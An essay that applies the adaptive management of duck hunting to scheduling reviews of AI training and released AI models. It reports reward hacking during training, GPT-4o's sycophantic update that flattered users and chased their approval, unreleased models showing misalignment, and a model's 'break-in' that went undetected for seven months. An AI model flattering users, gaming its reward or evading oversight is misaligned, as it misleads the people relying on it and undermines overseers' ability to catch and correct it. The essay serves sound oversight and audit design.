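A common complaint about adaptive management is that agencies announce it more often than they complete it. The duck programme has completed its yearly cycle for three decades, apart from a gap in the surveys in 2020 and 2021, when it relied on model predictions. Even so, it has learned slowly. After 11 years, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2006) still gave the hypothesis that hunting adds to natural deaths a weight of only 58 per cent for mid-continent mallards. *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (2011) reports that the weights later favoured that hypothesis more clearly and led to a more cautious policy than in the programme's early years.

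One probable reason is that managers rarely tried anything different. *Ep. 224* of a podcast by Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group, looks back on 25 years of liberal hunting regulations. Managers who repeat the same season learn how ducks respond to it, but little about how they would respond to a different one.

For black ducks, Canada has never used its restrictive or closed option under the programme, so the Service has to assume how many birds hunters would take under each. In the United States, the Service puts the probability that a looser season raises the harvest rate of adult males at only 70 per cent, so after years of annual reviews the managers still aren't sure that one of their main controls works.

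Defenders can reply that the programme exists to manage hunting, and that knowledge is useful only if it leads to better decisions. The finding that active experiments would add little for mallards supports this. Better population models can't settle questions about social values and attitudes to risk, but Johnson, Boomer and colleagues (2015) also argue in *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests* that the programme has made managers much more aware of how these affect their choices.

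Disagreement about values may explain why the slow cycle is harder to keep going. In *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests* (1999), Johnson and Williams considered unresolved value judgements the greatest threat to the programme, and the 2011 paper asked whether the institution could adapt enough. Anyone can look up a duck count in a table, but governments and hunters must agree on what they want before they can adopt a new rule. Williams and Brown (2018) use the term "double-loop learning" for learning about objectives, options and models as well as the resource, and they consider it at least as important as learning how the resource behaves. An overseer should reserve time and staff for it, because the yearly decision will always seem more urgent.

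### Applying the two cycles to AI training

In the fast cycle of AI training, developers make small corrections agreed on in advance, such as adding a penalty, withdrawing a flawed environment or pausing the run. Dynalize works this way. In the slow cycle, they ask whether the judge, the correction rule and the stated objective are still right.

Before each review, developers can write down how common they expect a hack to be under competing assumptions about its growth. If the forecasts keep missing in the same direction, they should revise their model of exploitation, as the Service did with its mallard models. Other reasons to revise the model are frequent overrides of the correction rule and a growing list of penalties with no improvement in an independent measure of quality.

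Developers can also test the schedule before training. SimHack, the simulator that predicts the onset of hacking, could serve as the operating model. They would need to add an imperfect detector, a correction rule, a lag and the effect of each correction on later training.

A small calculation shows why they should test several worlds. Suppose a hack reaches 1 per cent of outputs just after a review, and the developers must correct it before it reaches 20 per cent. They can examine 32 outputs every 10 steps or 80 outputs every 25 steps, which takes the same amount of labelling. If reviewers recognize every hack they see and the outputs are independent, the chance that the correction comes too late is:

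| World | 32 outputs every 10 steps | 80 outputs every 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Odds double every 20 steps, lag of 10 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Odds double every 20 steps, lag of 20 | Under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Odds double every 7 steps, lag of 10 | 4% | 100% |
| Odds double every 7 steps, lag of 20 | 42% | 100% |

In the two slow worlds, the schedules perform almost equally well, so a developer who tested only those might pick the longer interval because it needs fewer meetings. In the fast worlds, the longer interval's first review comes too late. The shorter interval isn't safe either if the lag is 20 steps. This calculation stops at the first correction, but a full simulation would also show whether the hack returns or another replaces it. No simulation includes an exploit that nobody has imagined, so a schedule that passes the test still needs some margin.

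The comparison with duck hunting is imperfect. Duck surveys count what managers want to conserve, though with some error, whereas the check in AI training is often another proxy, such as a second judge. Updating the weights given to rival models against that judge may then favour whichever model best predicts the judge's mistakes. Developers need some human ratings or confirmed answers in the slow cycle to notice this.

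Mallard populations also change slowly enough that decades of counts can inform the next decision. Each new AI model, however, may have a different starting point, training recipe and set of tasks, so old weights are at best a rough first guess. Training also pushes the policy towards any flaw that a correction leaves open, a problem that doesn't arise with ducks.

Developers have a large advantage over duck managers because they can repeat an experiment. They can copy a model at a checkpoint, apply a correction to one copy, leave the other alone and compare the results after the same number of steps. This makes active learning much less risky for them than for duck managers, who would have to endanger a real population to test an extreme hunting season. So the finding that passive learning does nearly as well as active learning for mallards may not hold for AI training.

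## Set the review schedule for a released AI system

Developers can copy a checkpoint to compare a corrected model with an uncorrected one, but they can't copy the users of a released model. People act on its answers, and withdrawing the model doesn't undo what they did. Even a model that never changes can become less suitable for its users as they begin to use it differently. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. A flattering answer can do much more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone formatting a spreadsheet.

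Release also adds an optimizer, because the company continues to revise the model and tends to keep the changes that users like. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during its first year in ChatGPT, about one every ten weeks.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses this term for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval, for example by exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

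In its first explanation of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, published on 2 May, it described an update that combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither explanation includes data that outsiders could use to test it.

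A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose, with invented scores, that an honest answer earns 8 from the primary signal and 5 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer earns 6 and 9. If the ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the flattering answer wins when

6(1 − w) + 9w > 8(1 − w) + 5w

This is true when w is more than one third. Raising w from 0.30 to 0.36 changes each answer's total by less than 0.2 points but reverses which answer training favours.

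### Why the pre-release review missed it

OpenAI reviewed the update before releasing it. It ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, asked experts to try the model, and checked for safety problems. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off.

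None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. The company therefore had to weigh good scores against a few experts' impressions, and it chose to release, which it later described as "the wrong call".

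The A/B test was a poor check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well on such a test. OpenAI's account gives only part of this explanation.

OpenAI's normal process already evaluates the model with all changes combined before launch. But it had no measure that could detect the problem, so repeating the same tests more often would not have helped.

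### How long the correction took

OpenAI's dates allow a rough division of the delay into stages:

| Stage | Date in April 2025 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Release the update to all users | Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | About 1 day |
| Monitor usage and feedback | Friday 25 to Sunday 27 | 2 days |
| Decide, and change the system prompt | Sunday 27, late at night | Hours |
| Start restoring the old version | Monday 28 | Less than 1 day |
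| Finish restoring it | About Tuesday 29 | About 24 hours |

Changing the system prompt, the instructions that the developer gives the model before each conversation, reduced much of the harm without retraining. The lag from the start of monitoring was about two days to a partial correction and four to a full one. OpenAI could act this quickly because it still had the old version. Repairing the training and review processes took longer and was still under way on 2 May.

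Expert testers noticed something wrong before the release, so the lag would be longer if counted from that first warning. Outsiders can't calculate it because OpenAI doesn't say when the warning came. Monitoring took about half of the four days, and a more specific alarm might have shortened it. Acting on the testers' doubts would have prevented all public exposure except the A/B test.

A gradual release limits the number of people affected while the developer works on a correction. Suppose a developer acts after n complaints, each day of use by one person has a probability p of producing a complaint, U people use the update each day, and the correction takes L days. Then

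days of exposure = n ÷ p + U × L

where one person using the model for one day counts as one day of exposure. With invented figures, let n be 1,000, p be 1 in 100,000 and L be two days. Releasing to 100 million daily users leads to 300 million days of exposure, and releasing to 5 million leads to 110 million. The smaller release reduces only the second term, because the developer needs the same amount of use to collect 1,000 complaints. It also takes 20 days to collect them instead of one.

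The formula assumes that people complain about the flaw. Many people in the A/B test responded favorably to sycophancy, so extending that test might only have made OpenAI more confident.

OpenAI responded with several changes to its review process. It said it would:

- treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good
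- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its general release
- give more weight to experts' hands-on testing
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

The sycophancy tests should help prevent a repeat, but they won't catch a problem nobody has identified yet. The power to block a release on qualitative evidence is more broadly useful, provided managers use it even when the scores are good and a launch date is near.

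A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes another way to find unknown problems. Reasoning models read real conversations and look for signs in users' reactions that the released model failed to help them. According to the post, this can reveal misbehaviour even when users don't notice it. The method should work well for a coding assistant that keeps making the same mistake, but it may work less well for flattery, because a pleased user gives few signs that anything is wrong.

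### Dates, capability gains and incidents

A developer can run a new evaluation on a fixed date, when a model's measured capability has risen by a set amount, or after an incident. The GPT-4o update and the recent acceleration of research at Anthropic show why one trigger isn't enough.

| Trigger | GPT-4o's sycophancy | Acceleration at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A date every three months | Could have been up to three months late | Produced a report on time, but its wording understated the acceleration |
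| A gain in measured capability | Probably no alarm, since the main change was in behaviour | Depends heavily on the measure |
| An incident | Led to a correction within days | No alarm, since no single failure revealed it |

Scheduling reviews by calendar date is useful because nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived. Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, relies on this. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, sets rules for the scope and timing of Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of Anthropic's models. When Anthropic introduced these reports in version 3.0, it committed to publishing one every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The second report came out on 14 August and covered February to July, a period at the long end of that range.

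A developer that reports regularly can still miss a safeguard that isn't working. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers and revised a past risk rating as a result. The gap lasted almost twice as long as the longest interval between reports. A developer can find this kind of failure sooner by testing each week that every safeguard stops known harmful requests.

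Capability-based triggers adjust automatically when progress speeds up, but they require a measure that keeps working. The same blog post says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to show further improvement. A broad index can also miss a gain in one area. The Risk Report described an internal system called Model 2 as somewhat more capable than the released Claude Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. He suspects that this gap understates Model 2's value for research, because Anthropic built it for internal use and may not have trained it in many general skills.

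Incidents provide the most concrete evidence. Mowshowitz quotes a journalist's report that OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and was holding back a larger run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz discusses another case, in which OpenAI withdrew a popular internal model for further testing even though this slowed its own research. He approves of the decision but warns against patching one symptom after another without finding the cause.

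An incident can trigger a review only after someone notices it, and by then the harm may be permanent. Anthropic took seven months to discover the January break-in by its model described earlier. Reviews triggered by incidents work best for failures that are visible, limited in scale and easy to reverse.

### How doubled progress affects a calendar schedule

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published the most thorough outside test so far of how fast an AI company's models are improving. From August to October it examined internal benchmark scores, training metrics and staffing data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not use the unreleased models itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so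 readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team would not have been surprised if the models were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The index had been rising at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

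If the pace doubles and the review interval stays the same, twice as much changes between reviews. To keep the amount of change constant, an overseer needs

new interval = old interval ÷ increase in pace

An interval of six months then becomes 3.2 months at a pace of 1.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Those figures would give intervals of 5.5 and 2.1 months.

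The lag between gathering evidence and publishing it makes this harder. The August report covered models as of 15 July, so its evidence was already a month old on publication. If the next report comes six months later, that evidence will be seven months old when it is replaced. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the same amount of progress takes only 3.7 months, so the evidence has to be replaced by then. If preparing a report still takes a month, the interval between reports has to fall to 2.7 months.

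However, the main fault in the August report was its wording, not its timing. The public version said that AI was making research at Anthropic significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Monthly reports with the same wording would have repeated the understatement.

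The wording mattered because a factor of two was also the threshold in Anthropic's policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

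On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not appear to meet it. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future research. The announcement came 118 days after the date described in the August report. At twice the earlier pace, 118 days brings as much progress as nearly eight months did before.

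An overseer could avoid some of this delay by deciding beforehand how to treat uncertainty. If 1.5 to 2.8 is a 95 per cent interval, there was roughly a 40 per cent chance that the pace had already passed two, even though the best estimate was 1.9. Under a rule that requires a review once this probability reaches, say, 25 per cent, the overseer would not have to wait for the best estimate to pass two.

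The choice of measure affects the answer just as much. METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. It was about 1.7 before the most recent internal models, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work.

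Cotra shows that a figure near 12 is compatible with a doubling of overall progress, because research output also depends on computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments contribute equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in discoveries. She estimates that discoveries must come two to three times as fast to double overall progress, so labour must be four to nine times as fast, and somewhat faster as the easy ideas run out. A developer who used staff surveys to decide when to review would therefore need a very different threshold from one who used benchmarks.

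A trigger also needs to lead to action. GovAI explains that under version 3.0, Anthropic commits to pursuing goals in its safety roadmap if it reaches the threshold for automated research, but it describes those goals as "no hard commitments". An outside review can show that a developer has crossed such a threshold, but it can't make the developer slow down.

### Measures that change the relative speed

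OpenAI has shortened the interval for one kind of review almost to zero. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), it said it monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In the safety rule, mT + L ≤ W, this makes T very small and leaves the lag, L, as the main constraint. A person still has to judge the alarms, and the monitor can still fail to recognize some behaviour. Monitoring training also can't show how a model's users will change after release.

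Anthropic has tried to lengthen the window. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by its chief executive, lists several voluntary measures. The company delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development.

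The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the delay. One likely reason is that much of the progress comes from smaller-scale research, which continues during the delay.

On that estimate, the delay adds very little to the response window, W. It could still be worthwhile if staff use the time to shorten the lag, L, because under the safety rule, cutting L by a day helps as much as adding a day to W. If six weeks of work on security and monitoring made corrections ten days faster, that gain would be several times larger than the time the postponement itself adds to W.

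As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This directly delays the process METR measured, in which each model helps to build the next. If a new model arrived every 90 days, and work on each one could start only once the previous one was helping, the wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and cut the rate of new models by 13 per cent. The real effect is probably smaller, because people and older models keep working during the wait. Two weeks gives reviewers time for a first look, but not for an outside assessment like METR's, which took 11 weeks.

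### A sample schedule that an auditor can check

The schedule below is for a chatbot that gets a major update about every ten weeks. The figures are illustrative, and a developer should replace them with its own measurements.

| When | What to do | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Before every update, however small | Run behaviour tests, including one score that plays no part in training; collect expert testers' objections | Results, each objection, and the name of anyone who overruled it |
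| At release | Give the update to 5 per cent of users for seven days, then to everyone | Dates and share of users |
| Every day after release | Have a fixed judge examine 300 random conversations; decide on any alarm within a day and restore the old version within another | Sample, alarms, and time of each decision |
| Every week | Send known harmful requests through each safeguard | Requests that got through, and date of repair |
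| When the capability index has risen 3 points since the last full review | Repeat the full evaluation, counting internal models | Index scores, and the date most staff gained access to each model |
| After a serious incident | Restore the old version first, then investigate the cause within seven days | Dates of first evidence, discovery, decision and correction |
| Three months after the last full review | Repeat the full evaluation even if nothing has happened, and publish it within 30 days | Forecasts from the last review, and what happened |

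A full review is due when the index has gained 3 points or three months have passed, whichever comes first. If the index rises by 1.5 points a month, the rate implied by Mowshowitz's comparison, it gains 3 points in two months, and the full review comes early. At half that rate, the gain would take four months, so the three-month review comes first. Starting the clock when staff gain access matters because an internal model can speed up research for months before the public hears of it.

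An auditor can work out which problems the daily checks are fast enough to catch. A sample of 300 conversations has a 95 per cent chance of including a behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of all conversations. Correcting the problem takes up to five days: two to collect daily samples, one to analyse them, one to decide and one to restore the old version. The schedule doesn't protect users from problems that become unacceptable in three days. For those, the developer has to rely on tests before release and on releasing the system to a small group of users first.

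The auditor should next compare the recorded dates with the deadlines and report the longest delay as well as the average. A missing date should count as a missed deadline. If an expert's objection was overruled but was correct, the auditor should look at who overruled it and on what evidence.

Reviewers could keep complete records and still recognize very few faults. To test this, the auditor can add conversations with known faults to the daily samples without telling the reviewers. Even if the reviewers catch all 20 planted faults, the true rate of missed faults could be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The planted faults should include kinds the developer has no test for, because GPT-4o passed every test that OpenAI had.

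The developer may have good reasons to keep some of this evidence private. METR's agreement with Anthropic offers a partial solution, because it allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. An auditor of this schedule should have the right to make the same disclosures and to publish every missed deadline.
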